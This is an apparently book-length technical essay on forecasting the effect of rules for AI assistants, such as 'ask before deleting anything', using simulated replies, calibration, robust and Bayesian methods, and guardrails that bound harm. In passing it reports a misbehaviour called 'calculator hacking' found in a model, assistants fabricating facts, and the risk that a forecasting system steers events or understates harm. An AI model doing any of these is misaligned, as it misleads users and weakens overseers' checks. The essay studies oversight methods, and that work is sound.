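A developer can also search the simulated replies for misbehaviour that no one has thought to count. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have discovered it before release. They did this search in retrospect, and calculator hacking is the only new type of misbehaviour they know of in the period, so the result is little evidence of how many other types such a search would miss.

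Rare failures are harder to find. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. The developer could improve the odds by choosing riskier openings and correcting for that choice, as in importance sampling, but only if it can guess which openings are risky.

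Using the same graders for the forecast and the real rate is another limit, because the two can match even if both are wrong. If a grader misses half of all lies in both sets of replies, the two rates still agree. OpenAI says its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others, so even the real rate of 322.3 is uncertain.

### Using the method to judge a written rule

Williams and colleagues compared models, but a developer could use the same method to compare rules. They would keep the model the same and replay each opening twice, once with "ask before deleting anything" in its instructions and once without. The replies would show how often the rule makes the assistant ask, and whether it asks before destructive steps. One possible side effect is needless requests for confirmation, and the simulation has already done fairly well at predicting these, since it predicted the fall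 in them.

This information can change what a developer needs to know about users. In the ask-or-act example, asking about every task is worthwhile only if users catch more than 50% of destructive steps. Suppose a replay shows that the assistant would instead ask before 90% of destructive tasks and 30% of harmless ones. It would then ask in 31.2% of all tasks, and the average loss would be

0.312 + 2(1 − 0.9q) = 2.312 − 1.8q,

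where q is again the users' catch rate. The rule now does better than acting without asking whenever q is above about 17%. Even hurried users might manage that.

The replay can't measure q, because it stops after the assistant replies. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This makes sense for counting bad replies, but to measure q, a developer would need a trial with real users or a user simulator whose catch rate matches theirs.

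The simulation would also have to run until the task was finished and record the final state of the files. The developer would then score how much was lost instead of counting bad replies, since some deletions do far more damage than others.

The openings of the recorded conversations also need changing, because the assistant may already have carried out several steps without asking, and the model might continue in the same way despite the new rule. Starting each task from the beginning would avoid this, but the developer would then have to simulate every later user message, and the users in the records would still not be used to the rule.

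To check the forecast after release, the developer could apply the rule to a random half of users and compare their losses with the other half's. Changes in usage, updates to the model and new tools would then affect both groups, so the difference in losses would measure the effect of the rule.

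## Putting an error range on a simulated result

Suppose an assistant follows a new rule through 10,000 simulated tasks and succeeds in 80% of them. The standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from 79.2% to 80.8%. In the earlier notation, this interval covers the sampling error E − M but not the misspecification M − V, so it doesn't show how far the simulated success rate might be from the real one.

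Robotics papers often report intervals of this kind. *DynamicManip* (2026), on robots that handle moving objects, gives them for success rates over 100 simulated trials, such as 79% to 92% for a goal-blocking task. It correctly describes them as uncertainty from running a finite number of simulated trials. They should not be read as ranges for a real robot's success rate.

The same mistake is possible when language models answer surveys in place of people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes limiting the number of simulated answers so that the interval stays wide enough to include the human average. If the real success rate in the example above were 0.68, the developer could use no more than about 42 of the 10,000 runs for the interval to include it. The right number depends on the gap between simulated and real answers, so finding it requires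 some information about real people.

### Averaging over many models

A developer who is unsure which world model is right can use several. In the Bayesian version, the developer gives each possible model a prior probability, updates these probabilities with data, and draws K models from the result, which is called the posterior. If V̂ₖ is the rule's value in model k, the estimate is

V̄ = (V̂₁ + V̂₂ + … + V̂_K) / K,

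and the range that contains the middle 95% of the V̂ₖ serves as the error range. An ensemble is a cheaper approximation, in which the developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points.

In the ask-or-act example, suppose 20 testers each face a destructive step and 16 of them stop it. If every value of the catch rate q was equally likely beforehand, q now has a 95% posterior probability of being between 58% and 92%. The loss from "ask first" is 3 − 2q, so the corresponding range is about 1.2 to 1.8. The whole range is below the 2.0 lost by "act".

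This range assumes that real users behave like the testers. If the testers knew someone was watching and read more carefully than usual, every model in the posterior contains the same error. If real users catch 30%, they would lose 2.4 per task, far outside the range. Using several language models to play the user has the same weakness if they are all too attentive.

The spread can work well when the form of the model is right and only data are lacking. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests intervals in small problems where a table can list every transition probability, so no important feature is missing from the model. The intervals contained the true value about as often as their stated confidence levels implied, especially at 90% and 95%. By contrast, *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, describes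 an ensemble whose networks were all wrong in the same way in one region of the data but disagreed very little there.

Many ensembles measure disagreement about the next state instead of the spread in a rule's value. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this disagreement as the average squared distance between each network's prediction and the mean prediction. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a similar measure on a released five-predictor world model of a four-legged robot. If the errors were normally distributed and the spread were the right size, 68% of true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction. The table shows the actual share for forecasts of up to 100 steps.

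| Ensemble | Within one standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Released model, used as published | 4.6% |
| Released model, each predictor run separately | 33% |
| Singh's rebuilt models, five predictors, run separately | 42% |
| Three independently trained networks, run separately | 48% |

The published method averages the five predictions at each step and gives all five predictors that average as their next starting point, so their differences can't build up as the real error grows. The predictors also share most of one network, so they share most of its mistakes. Letting each predictor continue from its own prediction solves the first problem, and training them independently reduces the second, but the intervals were still too narrow.

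The disagreement was still useful for finding weak predictions, since its size had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the size of the error. Singh also used recorded data to widen the intervals. The released model's one-standard-deviation intervals then contained close to the expected 68% of true values, but its two-standard-deviation intervals contained only 84% instead of 95%, because a few errors were very large. This evidence covers the predicted movements of one robot in one dataset, not the value of a policy.

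Disagreement within an ensemble of world models can fall even while their error grows. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) tested world models that predict a compressed code for each camera image, using four simulated control tasks with a physics simulator as the truth. When a forecast began in an unfamiliar situation, the ensemble's predictions differed widely at first. Within 50 steps the disagreement had fallen to its usual level, although the predicted body positions were moving further from the true ones. The forecasts had drifted back towards situations that were common in the training data. Those situations also tended to have high rewards, so the forecasts were too optimistic.

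### An explicit term for the model's error

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added the model's error to the equation:

z = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε.

Here z is a real observation in situation x, η is the simulation's prediction with adjustable parameters θ, and ε is measurement noise. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between the real system and the best-fitting version of the simulation. They gave δ a Gaussian process prior, which treats it as an unknown smooth curve that is zero on average. The error range for a real outcome then includes uncertainty about δ as well as θ.

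*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that leaving out δ often biases the parameters, because the fitting procedure adjusts them to match the data even if the model's structure is wrong.

Including δ creates a different problem, because the same data can fit several combinations of θ and δ. Suppose "ask first" really loses 2.4 per task, and the developer has recorded only this total. With a constant discrepancy, the model is 3 − 2q + δ. The combinations below all fit this total exactly, but they give different forecasts for what happens if the share of destructive tasks doubles to 4%.

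| Catch rate q | Discrepancy δ | Loss now | Forecast with twice as many destructive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The choice between them depends on the prior. The developer's original model predicted 1.1, which leaves a gap of 1.3 to explain. With normal priors, if the standard deviation for δ is twice that for the modelled loss, 80% of the gap goes to δ and q is about 82%. If the standard deviation for δ is half that for the modelled loss, 20% of the gap goes to δ and q is about 43%. Measuring the total loss more precisely doesn't change this split. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) makes the general point that the prior for δ can affect the estimated parameters however much data the developer collects.

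Tuo and Wu (2017) show in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* that the method is better at predicting outcomes than at finding the correct parameters. All three rows in the table give the same current loss. But a new rule creates situations that the data don't cover, and far from the data, the correction from a Gaussian process with a mean of zero returns to zero. The estimate then goes back to the uncorrected simulation's result, with an error range that depends almost entirely on how large the developer assumed δ could be.

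Separating θ from δ requires extra information. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) cites an example by Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan in which knowing the form of the discrepancy beforehand was the only way to reduce the bias. The developer could also measure more than one kind of outcome. Records of how often users stopped destructive steps, for example, would determine q, and the rest of the gap would be due to δ. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) instead restricts δ mathematically so that it can't reproduce the effect of changing a parameter. This gives a unique answer, but one that depends on the restriction.

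### The worst case in a set of models

A developer who doesn't want to assign probabilities can list the dynamics that seem plausible and calculate the rule's value under the worst of them. This approach uses a robust Markov decision process. Let U(s) be the set of plausible next-state probabilities in state s under the rule. With correct rewards, the worst-case value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

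V(s) = r(s) + γ × min Σ p(s′)V(s′),

where the minimum is over every p in U(s) and the sum is over next states s′. The developer starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so the guesses converge to a single answer.

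In the lost-files example, an assistant earns 1 per step until it loses the user's files. Suppose the developer knows only that the chance of losing them at each step is at most u. In the worst case, the chance is exactly u, so the robust value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − u)). The table uses γ = 0.99.

| Largest plausible chance of loss per step | Worst-case value |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 |
| 1% | 50.3 |
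| 5% | 16.8 |

The size of the set largely determines the result. If the developer sets the limit at 0.1% and the real chance is 1%, the guaranteed value of 91 does not hold. If the developer sets it at 5% to be safe, almost any rule for long tasks will look poor. A set fitted to data, such as a 95% confidence region for the probabilities, covers the sampling error in those data but not a change in users' behaviour under a new rule.

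The equation also assumes that the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case in one state does not restrict the worst case in another. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a Bellman equation works for all rewards, starting points and discount factors exactly when the set is rectangular.

A rectangular set can make the estimate far too pessimistic. Suppose users are either all careful or all hurried. Careful users lose 1.5 in time per question and catch 90% of destructive steps, so "ask first" loses 1.7 per task. Hurried users lose 0.5 per question and catch 30%, so it loses 1.9. Both losses are smaller than the 2.0 from "act". But a rectangular set also allows for users who are careful during harmless tasks and hurried during destructive ones. This combines the slow answers with the missed accidents, raising the loss from "ask first" to about 2.9.

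With only two types of user, the developer can avoid the problem by evaluating the rule once for each type. But in general, according to *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023), finding the worst case in a non-rectangular set is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all such problems unless P = NP.

A less cautious method takes a low value from an ensemble instead of the lowest. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, describe using the k-th worst model and propose a weighted average of the k worst that gives more weight to the lowest values. They prove that their version gives a lower bound on real performance, but only if the ensemble contains the true dynamics. They consider this condition easy to meet with enough data and a large ensemble. It would be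 harder to meet for simulated users if no model in the ensemble allowed for people getting tired of questions.

### Bounds for hidden confounding

When logged data has hidden confounding, an analyst can still report the range of values consistent with the data and the stated assumptions, instead of adding assumptions until only one value is left. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification.

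In the earlier confounding example, the assistant asked half of the users, and those users caught 64% of destructive steps. The log doesn't record how many steps the other half would have caught, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 32%, if they would have caught none, to 82%, if they would have caught all of them. The loss from "ask first" therefore lies between 1.36 and 2.36, ignoring sampling error. This range contains the true loss of 2.2, but it doesn't show whether "ask first" is better than "act".

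The developer can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden confounding is. A common limit applies to the odds of asking under the old rule, meaning the probability of asking divided by the probability of not asking. The odds estimated from the log are 1 for every user, and the developer assumes that each user's real odds are within a factor of Γ of that.

| Limit Γ | Possible catch rate | Possible loss |
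|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 64% | 1.72 |
| 1.5 | 55–70% | 1.60–1.90 |
| 2 | 48–73% | 1.54–2.04 |
| 9 | 36–80% | 1.40–2.29 |
| No limit | 32–82% | 1.36–2.36 |

"Ask first" is certain to be better only if Γ is below about 1.8. In the example, operators turned on the rule for 90% of careful users and 10% of hurried ones, so the correct limit is 9. A developer can't get this number from the log, because the operators recorded no reasons. The developer could ask the operators how they decided, or increase Γ and see at what value the verdict changes. Bruns-Smith (2022) recommends the second method in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*.

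Long tasks are much harder because uncertainty about the weights compounds with each decision. Under a limit of 1.5 in this example, the largest possible weight for one decision is 1.5 times the smallest, and over 20 decisions the ratio grows to about 3,300. Rawat reports that bounds of this kind widen exponentially with the number of steps, so for any realistic Γ they are useless beyond a handful of steps.

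Bruns-Smith obtains tighter lower bounds by using a robust Markov decision process and knowledge of the dynamics. The method assumes the hidden influence is redrawn at each step. This assumption might suit random interruptions, but a careful user usually stays careful for a whole conversation. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such persistent confounders as far more challenging.

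### Correction with paired real trials

The developer can also measure the simulation's error directly. In the example at the start, 10,000 simulated tasks had an average score of 0.80. The developer now picks 100 of those tasks at random and runs them for real. In 15 of them the assistant succeeds only in simulation, and in 3 it succeeds only in reality, so the real score is lower by 0.12 on average. The standard deviation of the difference is about 0.4. Prediction-powered inference adds the average difference to the simulated average:

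corrected estimate = average of all simulated scores + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs.

This gives 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.4²/100 + 0.4²/10,000) ≈ 0.08,

so the range is 0.60 to 0.76. The first term under the root comes from the 100 pairs and the second from the simulated tasks, whose scores also happen to have a standard deviation of 0.4. The second term is already a hundred times smaller, so even a million more simulated runs would hardly narrow the range.

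The calculation doesn't require the simulation to be right on average. A bad simulation makes the range wide but doesn't bias it. The benefit can be modest, however. With 100 real trials and no simulation, the range would be 0.68 ± 0.09. Adding ten thousand simulated runs narrows the margin to 0.08, which is about what 35 more real trials would do.

Control variates are an older version of the same idea. They multiply the simulated scores by a weight β before making the correction:

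corrected estimate = real average − β × (simulated average over the pairs − simulated average over all tasks).

With β = 1 this equals the formula above. If the simulation predicts individual results poorly, a smaller β reduces its influence. With many simulated runs and the best β, the variance is about 1 − ρ² times that of real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores across the pairs. This correlation differs from those in the robot studies, which compared average scores of different policies. A simulation can rank policies well and still predict poorly whether one policy will succeed at a particular task.

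The benefit depends heavily on this correlation. *Sim2Val* (2025) applied control variates to self-driving cars, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. For one measure of how close the car came to other vehicles at intersections, the correlation was 0.995, and 138 real samples gave as narrow an interval as 807 would have given without the simulator.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), the gains were smaller because it is harder to predict whether a robot arm will grasp an object. The team ran 60 paired trials and up to 700 extra simulations of one policy, whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of about 0.7. The average interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.160, which saved over 25% of the real trials. Another policy, with a correlation of 0.59, saved over 20%. When the team restricted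 that policy to easier starting positions, it scored 0.98 on real robots and the correlation fell to about zero. Simulation then gave no benefit, because the differences between real and simulated scores varied more than the real scores did, so the correction only added noise.

### When the real trials are easier

The correction assumes that the paired trials are a random sample of the situations the rule will face. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The real score is lower than the simulated one by 0.04 on easy tasks and by 0.20 on hard ones, so the overall difference is 0.12. If the developer runs all 100 real trials on easy tasks, the corrected estimate is 0.76. The differences also vary less on easy tasks, and if their standard deviation is 0.25, the range is 0.71 to 0.81, which excludes the true value of 0.68.

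If the developer knows which tasks are hard, it can run both hard and easy ones and weight them by their real shares. But the difference may not be visible in the task itself. Even with users and tasks chosen at random, a one-week trial of "ask first" could be easier than later use, because the questions would still be new to users. Tuning the simulation to match the 100 trials causes a similar problem, because the simulation would then match those trials more closely than it matches other cases.

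The guarantee holds only if the objects in the real trials and the extra simulations come from the same population, a condition Badithela and colleagues had to approximate. Their real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and their extra simulations used objects from a separate collection. In the test with a correlation of 0.59, the average simulated score was 0.820 for the objects used in the real trials and 0.772 for the extra objects. From these averages, the corrected estimate would be about 0.78, although the real average was 0.825. With only 120 objects, the gap between the simulated averages could be due to chance, but the extra objects might also be harder.

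The simple formula can also fail when harm is rare. In the ask-or-act example, suppose the simulated user catches 95% of destructive steps, including all of the 30% that a real user catches. The two then give different results in about 1.3% of tasks, so 100 paired trials have a 27% chance of showing no difference. If that happens, the formula would leave the estimated loss at 1.1, with no uncertainty from the pairs, when the real loss is 2.4. Methods that guarantee their intervals for small samples avoid this false precision by accounting for the largest possible loss, but if an accident causes a loss of 100, the resulting range would be very wide.

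### How often corrected intervals contain the truth

Checking whether an interval contains the true value requires knowing that value, so researchers test interval methods on problems where they know the answer. Badithela and colleagues generated artificial data to stand in for real and simulated scores, repeating this 100 times for each condition. Their intervals contained the true value at least as often as claimed in every condition. Intervals from a control-variate method contained it less often than claimed at the less strict confidence levels as the number of simulated scores grew. That method can underestimate its variance when there are few pairs of real and simulated scores. Most of the intervals that were narrower than those of Badithela and colleagues missed the true value too often.

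*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes a test on hospital records in which intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so in 89 of 100 trials. The records used for the correction came from the same group of patients as the quantity being estimated, so the test shows that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, but not whether a developer's real trials are representative.

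The same correction works when a language model grades the outcomes, with human grades in place of the real trials. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) simulated judges that were right 60%, 70% or 80% of the time. Intervals from the uncorrected grades usually contained the true value far less often than claimed, while corrected intervals came close to the claimed rate. For example, if 90% of replies are good and the judge is right about 80% of the good replies and 80% of the bad ones, it will approve about 74% of all replies. Grading more replies won't bring that figure closer to 90%.

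The correction is needed even when agreement with people is high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false positive was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". Corrected versions of nine standard tests, each tried on 2,046 artificial scenarios, kept false positives close to the intended rate when people graded a random sample, but did worse otherwise. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by resampling the data, for tests with fewer than 100 items, because they were too narrow in almost all cases.

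Off-policy estimates, which judge a new rule using data logged under an old one, have a similar weakness. *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports that one existing method generally missed its 80% coverage target because its model of outcomes was misspecified. *PERRY* (2025) combines logged data with artificial data and tests its intervals in 50 trials per setting. Small errors in the probabilities assumed for the old rule's actions did little harm, but coverage fell as those errors grew.

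An ordinary 95% interval will also be wrong more than 5% of the time if the developer checks the result after every real trial and stops as soon as it looks good. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulation with intervals that remain valid no matter when the developer stops.

Comparing several rules requires wider intervals, because each extra interval is another chance of a mistake. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) raises the confidence level of each interval so that all of them are right together with the stated probability. With 3 robot policies and 4 tasks, there are 12 real and 12 simulated success rates, and 95% confidence in all 24 requires about 99.8% confidence in each. At success rates like those in published robot studies, the paper finds that certifying a simulation this way would take hundreds to thousands of simulated and real trials for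 every combination of policy and task.

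## From an uncertain forecast to a judgment of the rule

A developer with an error range for a rule's value still has to decide whether to adopt the rule. In the ask-or-act example, suppose the evidence puts the users' catch rate q between 0.3 and 0.9, and the developer treats all values in that range as equally likely. "Act" loses 2.0 per task. "Ask first" loses 3 − 2q, which ranges from 1.2 to 2.4.

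### Expected loss, worst case and regret

The developer can compare the rules by expected loss, which averages over the possible values of q, or by worst-case loss, which is the largest loss at any plausible value. The developer can also use minimax regret, which means picking the rule with the smallest maximum regret across the plausible values. A rule's regret at a given q is how much more it loses than the best available rule for that q.

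| Rule | Expected loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Act" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 (if q is 0.9) |
| "Ask first" | 1.8 | 2.4 (if q is 0.3) | 0.4 (if q is 0.3) |

"Ask first" is better on expected loss and regret, and "act" is better in the worst case.

The usual argument for expected loss is that luck averages out over many tasks, which is true of accidents because they happen in some tasks and not in others. An error in q doesn't average out, because q has the same unknown value in every task. If the real q is 0.3, a developer who adopts "ask first" loses an extra 0.4 on every task, or 400,000 over a million tasks.

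Choosing by the worst case protects against this, but it ignores probabilities. It would favour "act" even if q had only a one in a million chance of being as low as 0.3.

Minimax regret also ignores probabilities. It agrees with expected loss here because both methods compare the middle of the range, 0.6, with the tie at 0.5. If q were 0.3 with a probability of 80% and 0.9 otherwise, "ask first" would lose 2.16 on average and "act" would be better, but minimax regret would still choose "ask first" because the regrets would stay the same.

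Regret also depends on which other rules are available. Suppose the developer adds a rule to back up every file before changing it, which loses 1.5 per task whatever the users do. At q = 0.3, the best loss is now 1.5 instead of 2.0, so the largest regret for "ask first" rises to 0.9, while the largest regret for "act" is still 0.8. Their order has reversed, although neither rule has changed. The backup rule is the best of the three on every measure, because its value doesn't depend on the quantity the developer can't predict.

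### What a measurement is worth

With only the original two rules, a developer who plans to use "ask first" would switch to "act" if they learned that q is below 0.5. This has a one in three chance of happening, and the switch would then save an average of 0.2 per task. Learning q exactly before choosing is therefore worth about 0.07 per task. That comes to about 67 over 1,000 tasks, which is less than the loss from one accident, and about 67,000 over a million tasks, which would justify an expensive trial.

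A small trial is worth less than knowing q exactly because it may not change the decision. If the developer watches one destructive step and the user misses it, the average estimate of q falls from 0.60 to 0.525. "Ask first" is still the better choice, so a single observation has no value. Two misses in a row would lower the estimate to 0.47 and change the choice, which makes two observations worth about 0.01 per later task. Ten observations are worth about 0.037 per later task, over half the value of knowing q exactly. If 2% of tasks include a destructive step, observing ten would take about 500 tasks.

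Ordinary use under "ask first" produces those observations, but use under "act" never does. The developer can therefore detect and correct a mistaken choice of "ask first", whereas a mistaken choice of "act" can last indefinitely. This is a reason to start with "ask first", as long as the developer keeps measuring after users have become used to the questions.

### Four verdicts

A developer can accept a rule despite uncertainty about q if the rule is good enough at every plausible value of q. "Ask first", for example, meets a loss limit of 2.5 across the whole range. The developer can likewise reject a rule that fails at every plausible value, as "ask first" would if the limit were 1.1.

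With a limit of 1.5, "ask first" passes only if q is at least 0.75, which has a probability of 25%. The developer can then withhold judgment and run a trial to measure q, if the information is worth the trial. Some rule has to stay in force in the meantime, and its losses count against waiting.

The developer can also accept a rule within limits. In the earlier replay example, an assistant asked before 90% of destructive tasks and 30% of harmless ones, which gave a loss of 2.312 − 1.8q. At q = 0.3 this is 1.77, so the narrower rule has a lower loss than "act" across the whole range and is the better choice by expected loss, worst case and regret. The developer could also limit a rule to a small group of users, a fixed trial period, or actions that the user can undo.

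### Bounding the probability of harm

An AI system could also apply this kind of caution to each action while it runs. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a guardrail that blocks an action if a plausible world model predicts too much harm. They compare the problem to a committee in which one member has the correct model, but no one knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the most pessimistic member's estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct one.

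Because some pessimistic theories are absurd, the method weighs each theory by its posterior probability given the data. For independent observations from an unchanging source, it picks the theory with the largest product

(posterior probability of the theory) × (probability of harm according to the theory).

The main result is that, after enough data, the chosen theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. The chosen theory is the one with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability, so another theory can have a product as large only if its probability of harm is at least as high. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data required.

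For data that change over time, Bengio and colleagues rank theories from most to least probable. They keep each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the resulting set contains the true theory at all times with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The highest probability of harm under any theory in the set is then an upper bound on the real probability of harm.

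Here is an invented case with three theories of the users.

| Users are | Posterior probability | Chance that a destructive step goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 70% | 10% |
| Average | 25% | 40% |
| Hurried | 5% | 70% |

The average forecast of harm is 20.5%. With α = 0.1, the set leaves out the theory that users are hurried, and the bound is 40%. But if the three theories started with equal probabilities, 95% confidence requires an α below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The hurried-user theory then stays in the set, and the bound is 70%. A guardrail with a limit of 30% would allow the step if it used the average forecast, but block it if it used either bound.

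These results assume that the true theory has some prior probability. If real users approve everything without reading, the true chance is 100%, and none of the three theories allows for that. More data would then favour whichever theory fits best, but that theory's forecast of harm would still be too low.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a toy problem with ten possible actions. Each action had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden pattern determined which features earned a reward. The agent had to learn the pattern from noisy rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. This setup represents cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. Each episode lasted up to 25 steps, and the team ran 10,000 episodes per setting.

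With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average forecast. For 95% confidence, the theorem would require a very cautious setting, with α below about 0.00005, because there are 1,024 possible patterns with equal prior probability.

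The limit on the risk of harm per action also matters. With a limit of 10%, the agent often died even when its guardrail used the true pattern. An agent that takes a 10% risk of death at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of dying.

The meaning of a rule can be uncertain too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an output violates at least one plausible interpretation of a policy. If the rule were "ask before deleting anything", the guardrail would probably stop an assistant from overwriting a file without asking, because overwriting plausibly counts as deleting.

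In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the danger that the forecasting system itself might steer events towards a goal. They propose training it only to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for what its forecasts bring about. They argue that this training would be unlikely to produce a predictor that consistently understates harm in the many related forecasts that a harmful plan would require. But their guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the real world, and it does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, such as simulating a user who is too attentive.

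### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should support claims of safety with a proof or a calculated bound, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. The proposal has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that world model.

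They rank world models from level 0, where the developer has no explicit model, to level 5, where the guarantee holds in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator, such as a video world model, is only at level 1. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects. At level 4, a proof connects the model to the laws of physics.

It is hard to model people both accurately and understandably, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. This adds a proof to the worst-case method. For example, if q could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, a verifier could prove that the expected loss of "ask first" is at most 2.4 per task.

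They also give a formula for an imperfect world model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1% and 100 steps, this lower bound is only 37%, the same figure as the guaranteed overlap in Lobel and Parr's bound.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal doesn't solve the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". The developer now has to show that the world model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort directly on what could go wrong and why.

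Andrew Dickson makes a similar objection, using the Perseverance Mars rover as an example. Engineers verified its landing software, but the proof covered the program's internal design, not the landing. Dickson adds that the most serious AI threats involve people and their surroundings, which nobody can model precisely enough for a proof.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied that an inexact model can support a guarantee as long as it is sound, meaning that the real behaviour falls within what the model allows. A monitor can also compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a safer backup system if they differ. Ammann accepted that the approach suits well-understood systems such as power grids better than chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

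The reply is right that exactness is unnecessary, but a sound range can be too wide to be useful. The range from 0 to 1 is certain to contain q, but it proves only that "ask first" loses between 1 and 3 per task, which isn't enough to rank it against "act". A narrower range would prove more, but the developer would need data on real users to justify it. The critics are therefore right that most of the difficulty is in the model for rules about people's attention. For a rule that software can enforce, such as keeping $20 in an account, a proof could cover nearly everything that matters.

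Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answered that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a model makes them explicit. They also argued that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a system can also succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes. Winfield's robot, for example, intercepted its target using a crude forecast that it renewed every half second.

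Later work has supported parts of both positions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but describes them as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment, pointing to methods that learn a simplified world model and measure the resulting error, so that an agent could keep improving a model it can also verify.

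*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. This limits how many safe cases a verifier can approve, but it doesn't make a sound verifier approve unsafe ones. A developer can also design a system to be easy to verify. For a simple rule, this limit therefore matters less than a mistake in the world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe to use, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and later updates.

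The largest practical test is a British government research programme that began in 2024. It originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in important industries and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In the May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof, and its first applications are in cybersecurity.

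According to the plan, AI agents will make proofs much easier to produce. As that happens, Ammann writes, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point. Cybersecurity is also a sensible choice, because the software itself can serve as the world model.

### Firm rules when prediction is poor

If forecasts are unreliable, an AI system might do better to follow firm rules than to calculate the consequences of each action. Philosophers have long debated this idea within consequentialism. Act consequentialism judges each act by its own consequences, while rule consequentialism judges acts by a code of rules and judges the code by the consequences of people accepting it.

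Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend making decisions mainly by rules, even if they are act consequentialists, who deny that rules determine what is right. As *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* explains, a theory can define the right act as the one with the best consequences without telling people to calculate consequences every day. The usual reasons for relying on rules are that people lack information and time, favour themselves when they calculate, and need to be able to predict one another. George Berkeley had a version of this idea in 1712. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, he wrote that the good of mankind determines the rule, but "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

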